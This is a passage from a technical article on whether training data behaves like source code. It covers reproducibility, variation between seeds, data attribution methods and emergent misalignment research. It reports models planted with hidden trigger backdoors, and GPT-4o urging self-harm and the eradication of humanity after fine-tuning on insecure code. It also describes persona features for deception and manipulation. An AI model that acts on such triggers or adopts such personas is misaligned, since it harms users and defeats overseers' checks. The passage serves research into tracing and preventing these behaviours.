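With the "almost nested" strings in the training data, all 100 networks learned equal counts. This result also supports the proposed mechanism. When the researchers recalculated the coefficients of existing networks on the modified data, the coefficients rose substantially for the nesting networks and hardly changed for the equal-count networks. Someone who wanted the networks to learn nesting might well have added these same strings as difficult negative examples, and the networks would have learned equal counts instead.

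The "almost equal" strings made nesting more common, as intended, but not for the predicted reason. They were expected to raise the coefficient at the equal-count solution, but the coefficients fell for all the networks, and most for those that had learned nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes tiny changes to the data, became inaccurate for changes this large. They attribute the weaker effect to how common such strings already were, at about 3,700 in every 100,000 random strings, compared with about 500 for "almost nested" strings.

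A developer who knew about the ambiguity could have fixed it more easily by adding strings like `())(` labeled false. The experiment leaves out such strings because it tests whether data can control what a network does on a kind of input that the data doesn't contain. That is closer to the position of someone training a language model, who can't list every situation in advance.

### Strengthening and suppressing a mechanism

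Wang and Murfet's other main experiment uses a language model with 3 million weights. Small language models usually develop an induction circuit, which helps them continue repeated phrases. If "the cat" has appeared earlier in a text and "the" appears again, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "cat". The circuit consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Heads in the first layer record which token came before each position, and heads in the second layer use this to find the earlier "the" and copy what followed it.

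The researchers measured 16 susceptibilities for each token of training text, one for each of the model's attention heads. Earlier work had shown that the second principal component of these numbers, their second most important pattern, separates repeated phrases from other text. The researchers used this component to pick out the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, then trained new models in which errors on those tokens counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual. This changes the loss, not the text, but counting a token twice is much like having more such tokens in the data.

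They trained four models at each setting. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Weights of 2 and 4 made it form earlier and more strongly. Models with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

With a weight of 0, the intervention also changed the models' responses to numbers, word endings and some punctuation. On the original text, the unmodified model used for comparison had a lower loss than any of the modified ones. Collecting the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the original model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, but they haven't shown that the method works on one.

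These experiments support Karpathy's view. Changing only the examples led all 100 bracket networks to the same rule, and changing the weights of some tokens switched a mechanism on or off. But with the original bracket data, the rule a network learned depended on the seed and the order of the examples. Wang and Murfet also needed trained networks of both kinds to find which strings to add, so they didn't work out the edit from the dataset alone. The networks' weights contained information that the data lacked. Li and colleagues could usually predict which rule a network would apply to unfamiliar strings from how its attention heads behaved on ordinary ones.

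### How much language models vary between seeds

Bracket strings are artificial, and real text might constrain a language model more tightly. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All runs used the same 300-billion-token collection of English text. The seed changed the starting weights and how the software shuffled and grouped the documents.

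Accuracy on standard tests was mostly stable between seeds. The only clear outliers were two of the 410-million-weight runs, in which the loss had spiked during training. Individual answers varied much more. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It fell from about 0.7 early in training to about 0.5 at the end. On questions with four equally likely options, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models give the same answer about 62% of the time.

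Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied the same family of models more closely. They compared the probabilities that models with different seeds gave to the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log( p(s) / q(s) )

The sum runs over every possible next token s, and p and q are the two models' probabilities. The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly.

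The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they became less alike as they began to use context. Their predictions improved throughout this period, so they were fitting the data better in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar, while the smallest models were about as different at the end of training as at the start.

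Models with different seeds agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare tokens, they disagreed more at the end of training than before it began. This fits a limited version of Betker's claim that models trained on the same data converge. They seem to converge where the data has many examples, and more so as they get larger, but Fehlauer and colleagues tested no models with more than 410 million weights.

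*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) provides some evidence for larger models. It reports three runs of a model with 3 billion weights that differed only in the starting weights and the order of the data. Their average test scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and their scores on a test of grammar alone differed by up to 1.6 points. The close averages are reassuring for a developer who cares about overall quality, but models with the same average can get different questions right, as the smaller models did.

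### Whether a training run can be repeated exactly

Running the training again with the same seed often produces different weights, because the processor may add the same numbers in a different order. The order can change the total because a processor keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. Suppose it keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding 0.4 to 0.4 first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

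Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that developers use for most training, split long sums into thousands of parts and may combine them in a different order each time, which can slightly change the result. Training can then magnify these differences. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that an extremely small disturbance early in training reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge, though the effect fades quickly if the disturbance comes later. In older experiments with image classifiers, Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, found that the standard deviation of test accuracy between runs was 0.027 with different seeds and 0.02 with the starting weights and data order held fixed.

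Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so has drawbacks. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with 1.6 billion weights from the company Gensyn. They distinguish determinism, getting the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, getting exactly the same bits on different kinds of hardware. Their software performs every sum in a fixed order. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position in a sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how the chips divide the work. It also keeps the training text in the same order however many chips are running.

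According to Gensyn, anyone can use the published data, code and saved states to replay a single training step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches exactly. Replaying all 80,957 steps on one machine isn't feasible, so the company proposes that many people each check a few. The original run used 48 high-end GPUs for about a month. Training was roughly five times slower than with standard optimised software. This is partly why the model was trained on only a tenth as much text as a comparable Allen Institute model and scored lower on average.

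Reproducibility on a single type of hardware is easier to achieve, but it is still unusual. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a debugging tool used at ByteDance. They found that with modest care they could make two production runs match bit for bit, even when the runs used somewhat different software. They still consider determinism across the whole system too costly for production, "if not infeasible". DeepSeek may disagree, since *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) says that the company made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic.

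Zhou and colleagues wanted matching runs because training software has bugs. In one run on about a thousand GPUs, an alert went off after more than 3,000 steps, and experts spent five days looking for the cause without success. The cause was a timing error in one piece of GPU code, which corrupted a few numbers when rare combinations of tokens appeared. The first visible change in the loss was about 0.00001. Because the error was in the code rather than the training data, nobody could have found it by studying the data.

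A training run can therefore meet the strict standard for software builds if its developers publish the data, code and settings and use the slower arithmetic. But the seed is one of those settings. Open-1B was trained with the seed 42, and running the same code on the same data with the seed 43 would produce different weights. Different compilers also produce different binaries from the same source code, so it matters more whether the two networks would behave alike. The experiments with seeds suggest that they would on common inputs, but much less reliably on rare or unfamiliar ones.

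### Why reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset

In reinforcement learning, as the Instella-MoE example showed, developers supply tasks and rewards, and the model writes the text it learns from. Every update to the weights therefore changes the text that the next update uses. In supervised training, updating the weights doesn't change the examples.

When a model trains on its own attempts, the training text depends on the model's existing abilities. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten. A batch of 50 attempts will contain about five correct solutions, and training can make solutions like those more common. A weaker model that never solves the problem produces no correct solutions to learn from, even if it has the same task and reward. Two models that start with different weights will therefore train on different text.

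At this stage, the tasks and the code that calculates the reward are better candidates for source code than the model's outputs, because they are the text that people write and edit. Developers could save everything the model writes as a dataset, but that dataset would exist only after the run. Training another model on it would also be a different procedure, and may produce a different program, because that model would imitate someone else's attempts instead of learning from its own.

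Tasks and rewards, like examples, can fail to determine which program is learned. Wang and Murfet discuss an agent rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that is usually in the corner of its environment. Going to the cheese and going to the corner earn similar rewards during training, but the two policies behave differently when the cheese is elsewhere. The researchers cite recent theory suggesting that training may produce the simpler policy even when it earns somewhat less reward. They hope patterning could one day make training less likely to produce such policies, but their experiments don't test this.

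Exact repetition is also harder in reinforcement learning, because a rounding difference can change the training text itself. The model trains on responses written by a program called the generator, which picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A tiny change in a probability can occasionally lead the generator to pick a different token, and everything it writes after that may differ too. A second program, the trainer, updates the weights. The two programs often run on different software or split the calculations across different numbers of chips. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) explains that they can then calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

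vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a demonstration that removes this mismatch by making both programs perform the same operations in the same way. The demonstration trains a model on school mathematics problems, runs on a single machine, and alternates strictly between writing and training. Its developers say this strict alternation is uncommon in large runs. Another widely available training library, verl, offers a fully repeatable mode. According to verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, this mode typically reduces speed by 10–30%, or more if a second network provides the rewards. The documentation recommends it only for debugging, testing and research. The mode doesn't support agents that act over several turns, whose training text can also include output from their tools and surroundings.

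## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

When a conventional program crashes, the programmer usually gets a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress with a line number for each. Training leaves no such record inside a network. Every step moves most of the weights a little, later steps move them again, and the finished weights hold only the total. To find out which examples led to a behaviour, researchers therefore estimate how the network would behave if it had trained without particular examples. They call this data attribution.

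### The effect of one example

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, state the question in terms of the training function A introduced earlier. Each training example gets an importance, wᵢ, which multiplies the example's loss during training. An importance of 1 means that the example counts as usual, 2 that it counts double, and 0 that the network never learns from it. Everything else about training, such as the architecture and the learning rate, stays fixed inside A. The investigator also chooses a query φ (phi), which is a measurement of the finished network, such as its loss on one test question. Together these give

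f(w) = φ(A(w))

where w is the list of all the importances. Ordinary training sets every importance to 1. The effect of removing example i is the value of f with wᵢ = 0, minus its value with every importance at 1.

Calculating this directly takes one retraining per example, which is impractical for a corpus of billions of documents. It can also mislead when examples overlap. Suppose two web pages make the same false claim. Removing either page might change nothing, because the model would still learn the claim from the other, but it would not learn the claim if both were removed. A full accounting would require retraining on every possible subset of the data, and even 30 examples have more than a billion subsets. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bergson*, a paper on a free software library for attribution, that practical methods avoid this by assuming that the effect of removing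 a set of examples is roughly the sum of their separate effects. For the two web pages, that sum would be close to zero, which understates the effect of removing both.

Tracing is also difficult because two networks trained on the same data with different seeds can answer differently, as the experiments with seeds showed, and no method can trace that difference to the data. Most attribution methods therefore estimate how removing an example would change the network's average behaviour over many seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the seed and the order of the examples, and estimate how removing an example would have changed that particular run. Someone investigating a deployed model probably wants the answer for the run that produced it. A developer who plans to retrain with a new seed needs the average, which they can calculate by repeating the single-run analysis for several seeds.

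### The influence function

The oldest shortcut comes from robust statistics, which studies how much single observations can distort a result. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, trace it to the 1970s and credit Koh and Liang with reviving it for neural networks in 2017. The method calculates how the trained weights would shift if an example counted slightly more or less in training, then extrapolates linearly to estimate the effect of removing the example.

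Suppose that training has reached the weights θ with the lowest total loss. At that point the gradients of the examples' losses cancel out, so they sum to zero. Now raise the importance of example j by a small amount δ (delta). Its gradient, ∇Lⱼ, counts slightly more than before, so the sum becomes δ∇Lⱼ instead of zero, and the minimum moves. If the weights move by Δθ, the sum changes by HΔθ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how quickly the gradient changes as each weight moves. At the new minimum the two changes cancel:

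HΔθ + δ∇Lⱼ = 0, so Δθ = −δ H⁻¹∇Lⱼ

The query changes by its own gradient, ∇φ, multiplied by this shift. Removing the example means setting δ to −1, which gives the estimate

change in φ ≈ ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lⱼ

The example gradient ∇Lⱼ measures how strongly the example pushes on the weights, and it is near zero for an example the network already fits well. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ determines how far the weights move when that push is removed. They move further in directions where the loss is flat than in directions where it curves steeply, because in steep directions the other examples hold them in place. The query gradient ∇φ measures how much the behaviour under investigation depends on each weight. It is needed because an example can move many weights without affecting that behaviour.

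The whole calculation fits on a page for the program y = θx. Take the training points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The first two suggest multiplying by one, while the last suggests multiplying by two and might be a mistake in the data. With the loss used earlier, ½(θx − y)², the best weight is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x²:

θ = (1 + 4 + 18) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 23/14 ≈ 1.643

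The Hessian here is a single number, the sum of the squared x values, which is 14. If the query is θ itself, the query gradient is 1, and the estimated effect of removing a point is that point's gradient, (θx − y)x, divided by 14.

| Point removed | Gradient | Estimated change in θ | True change in θ | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.643 | +0.0459 | +0.0495 | 1/14 |
| (2, 2) | 2.571 | +0.184 | +0.257 | 4/14 |
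| (3, 6) | −3.214 | −0.230 | −0.643 | 9/14 |

The estimate is good for (1, 1) and poor for (3, 6). Without (3, 6), θ would be exactly 1, but the influence function predicts about 1.413. The error arises because removing a point removes its curvature as well as its gradient, and the influence function accounts only for the gradient. The point (3, 6) contributes 9 of the 14 units of curvature, a share that statisticians call its leverage. The influence function divides −3.214 by all 14 units, but dividing by the 5 that remain gives the true change of −0.643.

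This failure is a problem because someone tracing a fault is often looking for this kind of example, an unusual one that the fit depends on heavily. The estimates still put the three points in the right order, which may be enough for an investigator who only wants to know where to look first.

### From three points to billions of weights

A network's Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with a billion weights would need a table of 10¹⁸ numbers, which is too large to store or invert. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers usually stop earlier, where the loss may still curve downwards in some directions. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual remedy, which is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation with no downward curvature, and add a small constant along its diagonal so that it has an inverse.

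They then need the inverse of that matrix multiplied by the query gradient. The LiSSA algorithm computes this product through repeated small corrections, often thousands of them. Another algorithm, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the matrix with two much smaller ones, which describe the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights. Its full block of the matrix would hold about 280 trillion numbers, while the two small matrices hold about 17 million each. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to study how large language models generalise from their training data, and later papers commonly compare new methods against it.

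Every training example also has a gradient as long as the network's list of weights. TRAK, another method from 2023, multiplies each gradient by random numbers to compress it into a much shorter list. This roughly preserves the products between gradients, which are all the influence formula requires. TRAK averages the result over several saved models. For k models, N training examples and n queries, it calculates k × (N + n) gradients. A more recent method, TrackStar, also compresses the gradients and keeps them on disk, so that investigators can run new queries against them later.

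These methods normally need an extra pass over the training data after training ends. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) avoids this by saving compressed versions of the gradients that training already calculates. This added 2.6% to the time needed to fine-tune a model with a billion weights, compared with 10.7% for the best configuration of an existing tool, LogIX. With 6.9 billion weights, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. The two tools predicted the results of retraining equally well on a small network. But when Nautiyal planted a back door and some wrongly labelled examples in training data, attribution was no better at finding them than simpler methods, such as sorting the examples by the size of their gradients. This is discouraging because many people want to use attribution for debugging.

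### Following the whole training run

Influence functions and TRAK use the network's state at one moment, or at a few saved moments, and treat it as if it were at a minimum of the loss. SOURCE, from 2024, approximates the training run more closely by dividing it into a few segments and assuming that the gradients and curvature stay constant within each. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC calculates the exact derivative of the query with respect to each training example's importance, through every step of training.

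The training table for the single example (2, 4) illustrates this. Each step adds 0.4w(2 − θ) to the weight, where w is the importance of that example. With w = 1, the three steps added 0.8, 0.48 and 0.288. A small increase in w increases each addition in proportion. However, a weight closer to 2 leaves a smaller error for the next step to correct, so each later step keeps only 60% of the gain. The 0.8 from step 1 shrinks to 0.288 over two later steps, the 0.48 from step 2 shrinks to 0.288 over one, and the 0.288 from step 3 stays as it is. The derivative of the final weight with respect to w is the sum of the three, 0.864.

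The ordinary influence function gives 0.432 for this run, half the exact derivative, because the program hasn't reached the minimum after three steps. The exact derivative is also only a rate of change. Linear extrapolation from it gives a drop in θ of 0.864 when the example is removed, but the actual drop would be 1.568, because the program would have stayed at 0 without its only example.

MAGIC does this calculation backwards from the end of the run, using the algorithm from Engstrom and colleagues that recomputes most intermediate states instead of storing them. Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single query, MAGIC is faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, which took 20 to 100 times longer in Ilyas and Engstrom's test on small photographs. But its total computation grows with every new query, while theirs stays roughly constant.

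It also works only if training is smooth, which means that doubling a small change in an example's importance roughly doubles the change in the result. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training normally for a few hundred steps and starting the attribution from there is often enough to fix this. But the analysis then leaves out whatever the network learned in those first steps.

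Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed when an investigator has many queries. Because derivatives add, one backward pass can measure any weighted combination of queries with the same computation as a single query. Chen and colleagues measure a few well-chosen combinations and use them to estimate the influences for each query. Their choice of combinations depends on the purpose. To recover the full table of influences with the smallest total error, it is best to concentrate on the queries with the largest influences. An investigator who wants every query to be about equally accurate needs different combinations, because a few queries with large influences would otherwise take up the available backward passes.

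### How well the estimates match retraining

The standard test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove a random subset of the training examples, such as 1%, retrain the network on the rest and measure its output on a query. They repeat this with hundreds of different random subsets. They also use the attribution method to predict each result, normally by adding up its scores for the removed examples. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predictions and results, averaged over many queries. It is 1 if the method ranks all the retrained networks correctly, and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

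The score depends only on order, so a method can score well despite large errors. In the three-point example, if we remove one point at a time, the influence function would score a perfect 1 even though its estimate for (3, 6) is off by a factor of 2.8.

Ilyas and Engstrom report that, with 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC also got the sizes of the changes nearly right, while TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off that the researchers had to rescale their predictions to fit them on the same graph.

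Quirke and colleagues, mainly at the research organisation EleutherAI, wrote their own version of MAGIC and repeated one of the experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times.

| Method | What it uses | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final weights | 0.257 |
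| TrackStar | The final weights, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

A rank correlation of 0.257 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in rank. MAGIC scores higher than the rest partly because it follows the same run, with the same seed, as the retrained networks it has to predict. Still, these scores show that the methods feasible for large models predict the effects of retraining poorly.

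MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, because its straight-line estimate gets worse further from the original dataset. In Chen and colleagues' tests on an image classifier, its score fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. Their other method uses less compute but is much less accurate. For 500 queries about the classifier, it scored 0.34 with 50 backward passes and 0.45 with 100, while MAGIC needs 500 passes. On a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, it scored 0.39 and 0.55, compared with more than 0.99 for MAGIC. It still did better than the alternatives they tried with the same compute, but an investigator with a large model has to choose between a few accurate answers and many rough ones.

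Removing random examples is also an easier test than removing the ones the method ranks highest, which is what a developer would do in practice. Quirke and colleagues tried the harder test on a model of 7 billion weights whose original training data had been filtered to exclude hazardous biology. They fine-tuned it on text related to biosecurity and used MAGIC to score each token by its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%, so the tokens that MAGIC picked contributed much more than average.

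### Examples that state a fact and examples that move a prediction

When someone asks where a language model got a claim, attribution often finds documents that don't make the claim. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) cites research on tracing facts in which influential examples supported an answer without stating it. These examples had taught the model about the person or thing in the question, or about the kind of relation involved. For example, a model asked for an obscure chemist's birthplace might rely on pages that connect her name with Hungary, and on thousands of sentences about other Hungarian scientists born in Budapest.

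*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which influence functions picked out training documents that had affected a model's translation of a passage into Chinese, although none of them matched the wording exactly. A search for matching text would have missed these documents, because it finds where a statement appears, while attribution estimates what made the model likely to produce it. If a developer deletes every page that states a false claim, the model may still arrive at the claim by analogy with other pages.

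Deleting the most influential documents can also change a model's behaviour less than hoped. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million weights. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents and training again reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

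Part of the problem was that whole documents were too large a unit. A document could score highly because it contained toxic passages, or because of common function words or a few odd tokens in otherwise harmless text. Coalson and colleagues therefore scored individual tokens and subtracted each token's influence on harmless queries. They then trained models to avoid small clusters of the highest-scoring tokens, which made up about 2% of the text. This reduced toxicity four- to tenfold in models with up to a billion weights. The original ranking had some use, but deleting the documents at the top of it would not have repaired the model.

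### Tracing mechanisms and personas

The query can be part of the network, such as a single neuron or attention head, instead of an output, as in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026). According to *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026), the method estimates which examples helped or hindered the formation of a part that researchers have already identified. With an induction circuit, for instance, an investigator can ask which texts taught the network to continue repeated phrases.

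For many behaviours, nobody knows which parts of the network are responsible. Habibi and colleagues therefore use a simple formula that imitates the behaviour, and attribute changes in the formula to training examples. They studied when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, refuses a request. Their formula predicts refusal from 75 features of the model's internal activity. They extracted these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity as a combination of a few active features, many of which people can label. They took one training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples and calculated how it would change the formula. The method separates a step's effect on how strongly the features respond to a prompt from its effect on how readily the model refuses when the features stay the same.

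The formula only roughly imitates the model. On a set of harmful prompts, half of which the model refuses, it predicts the model's choice correctly 63.9% of the time. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, its accuracy is 69.6%, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. It was still of some use. Many of the 200 examples affected features other than the intended ones, and fine-tuning without the worst of these improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. The experiment suggests that attribution may be informative even when the description of the behaviour is crude, though it covers only one behaviour in one small model.

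Several groups have applied attribution to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Gradient-based attribution needs a query expressed as a number, and nobody has a formula for bad behaviour. Quirke and colleagues describe a method in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and a second model scores each one for bad behaviour. The scores act as rewards in a loss like the one used for reinforcement learning, and the gradient of that loss serves as the query. In earlier work with this method, Jaburi and colleagues removed the training examples it identified as responsible, which reduced misalignment by at least about as much as removing examples chosen with a leading classifier of harmful text.

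Other researchers start from features that represent personas, the characters a model can adopt. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) applies the influence formula to a direction in the network's internal activity, such as one for an "evil" persona, instead of to an output. The query is therefore about the model's representation of a concept and doesn't depend on any particular wording.

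Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked where such features come from. In four openly available models, they found that misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Artificially strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's responses misaligned, and adjusting the features in misaligned models brought behaviour nearly back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for those that most influenced the features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

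Fine-tuning models on the documents did not reliably make them misaligned, so the link from web page to persona to bad behaviour may not be a complete explanation. Fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did cause misalignment, even in other models. The stories may have taught the models what a villain is like without making them act like one. A document's influence on an internal feature is therefore weak evidence that the document alone would produce the behaviour, and the format of the text seems to matter as much as its subject.

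### Several stages and changing data

A behaviour that appears after fine-tuning can depend on something the model learned in pretraining, as the persona features suggest. To trace it, an investigator needs the data and saved states from every stage of training. Quirke and colleagues point out that for models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers publish only the final weights, outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on fine-tuning they carry out themselves. In their language-model experiment, Chen and colleagues likewise analysed only their own fine-tuning, not pretraining. The most accurate methods therefore work best on fine-tuning, which uses the least data of any stage.

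Reinforcement learning raises a more basic problem because the model trains on its own attempts (rollouts), and each update changes the rollouts that follow. A method that treats the saved rollouts as a fixed dataset ignores the fact that leaving one out would have changed the later ones.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes a test of attribution methods with a known answer. Nautiyal taught a model with 1.5 billion weights to respond to the invented word "frobnitz" with the string "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples introduced the association. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, some of the rollouts that contained the string received extra reward. A good attribution method should find these rollouts.

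In three closely matched earlier runs, Nautiyal retrained without the rewarded rollouts, and the share of test prompts that produced the string fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Leaving out the same number of random rollouts changed nothing. In one of the runs without the rewarded rollouts, the trigger still worked about 65% of the time because of the ten supervised examples, so both training stages contributed to the behaviour.

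Standard gradient methods seemed to find the rewarded rollouts, which made up about 40% of those they ranked highest, compared with about 9% expected by chance. But Nautiyal also ranked the rollouts by gradient size alone, using no information about the behaviour being traced, and this did equally well or better in two of the three runs. In this kind of reinforcement learning, as in the training of Instella-MoE, a group of responses that all get the same reward produces no update. The extra rewards created differences within groups, which made the gradients larger. The methods had found the steps at which the model learned something, but among those steps they did no better than chance at picking out the right rollouts.

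When Nautiyal calculated a separate gradient for each rollout, the results varied between runs. In the three runs, a standard method, corrected for the fluency of the text, ranked a rollout with the behaviour above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. When the second model was tested on a fresh set of rollouts, the 62% fell to 53%. The gradients of the trigger tokens alone did give a signal in all three runs, which suggests that scoring whole responses hides the few tokens that matter. This is one researcher's study of a small model with an artificial behaviour. Most behaviours that worry developers would be harder to trace, because nobody plants them in a known set of rollouts.

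### What a score can support

A stack trace records what the program did. Running the same binary on the same input normally produces the same trace, which usually lists only a few lines of code. The mistake may be elsewhere, but the programmer can read those lines and reason backwards from them. An attribution score instead estimates what the model would have done if the training data had been different. Every training example gets a score, and an example with a high score may contain no mistake.

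Bisection is a closer equivalent in conventional programming. When reading the code doesn't reveal a bug, programmers rebuild older versions until they find the change that introduced it. This is also a counterfactual test, but each rebuild takes little computation and gives a definite answer. Bisection works because one change is usually responsible for a bug, which may not be true of a network's behaviour. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users too readily. They found that its causes were spread across the whole set of preference data, so filtering them out meant losing much of the data.

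The scores can also be open to manipulation when money or credit depends on them. For example, hospitals that train a shared model without exchanging patient records might divide payments according to each hospital's measured contribution. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single participant in such a scheme can inflate its score by adding a few artificial examples from categories its own data lacks, chosen so that its updates resemble those of honest participants. The shared model stays just as accurate, so checking its performance doesn't reveal the manipulation.

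Matlin and colleagues argue that, even when attribution scores are accurate, the examples that have influenced a model most so far need not be the best ones to train it on next. Simple sums may have done the most to teach a model arithmetic, yet more of them would add little once it can do arithmetic. Advanced problems that had no effect early in training might now help a lot. They therefore want developers to use attribution to find general properties of useful text, and then to test those properties on new data. They argue for this position without new experiments, but say it would be refuted if selection rules found through attribution did no better than simple text classifiers on new text, when both use the same total amount of computing.

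## Whether reading the data predicts the behaviour

Attribution traces a behaviour back to the data, while code review involves reading the code to predict the behaviour. If datasets are source code, a careful reader should be able to predict, at least roughly, what training on one will produce. Barez and colleagues are less hopeful about current practice, writing that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

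Readers have the best chance of predicting a model's behaviour from its fine-tuning data, because many fine-tuning datasets contain only a few thousand short examples, which one person could read in a few weeks.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The model's answers on other subjects also changed, which someone reading the data would probably not have predicted. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and argued for eradicating humanity. This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment.

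A second model, the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude nonsense. On eight selected questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on the same vulnerable code with requests that presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. A reviewer would have had to read the requests to tell the two datasets apart, and would still have had to guess that the difference affects how a model answers questions about money or boredom. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, mentions that a survey of experts before the result was published showed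 it was highly unexpected.

A reviewer today would flag such a dataset, and some evidence suggests that this kind of judgement works. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Twelve of these had a control dataset with the same prompts but good answers. The controls caused almost no misalignment, so a person who read the answers would usually have identified the dangerous datasets correctly.

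Harmless-looking data is harder to judge. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, paired chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site with either the highest-voted answer or the most downvoted one. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-voted ones caused some too. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on an outdated classification of birds unexpectedly shifted a model's apparent identity. It also cites an argument that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that experiments should mix in ordinary data. If so, these surprises may be rarer in practice than in the laboratory.

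Sometimes a model's behaviour depends on a property of the data that few reviewers would check, such as the length of the answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately fine-tuned a model on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behaviour, and the model then stayed aligned through another round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the restored model again.

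### Two explanations

Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects. Nadaf contrasts two accounts. In the first account, bad answers are evidence about the sort of author who would write them. The model already represents different kinds of author because it learned to predict text by all of them, and fine-tuning strengthens one kind across every subject. In the second, the breadth is a by-product of optimisation, because the changes that help with the narrow task happen to fall on weights that also affect other behaviour.

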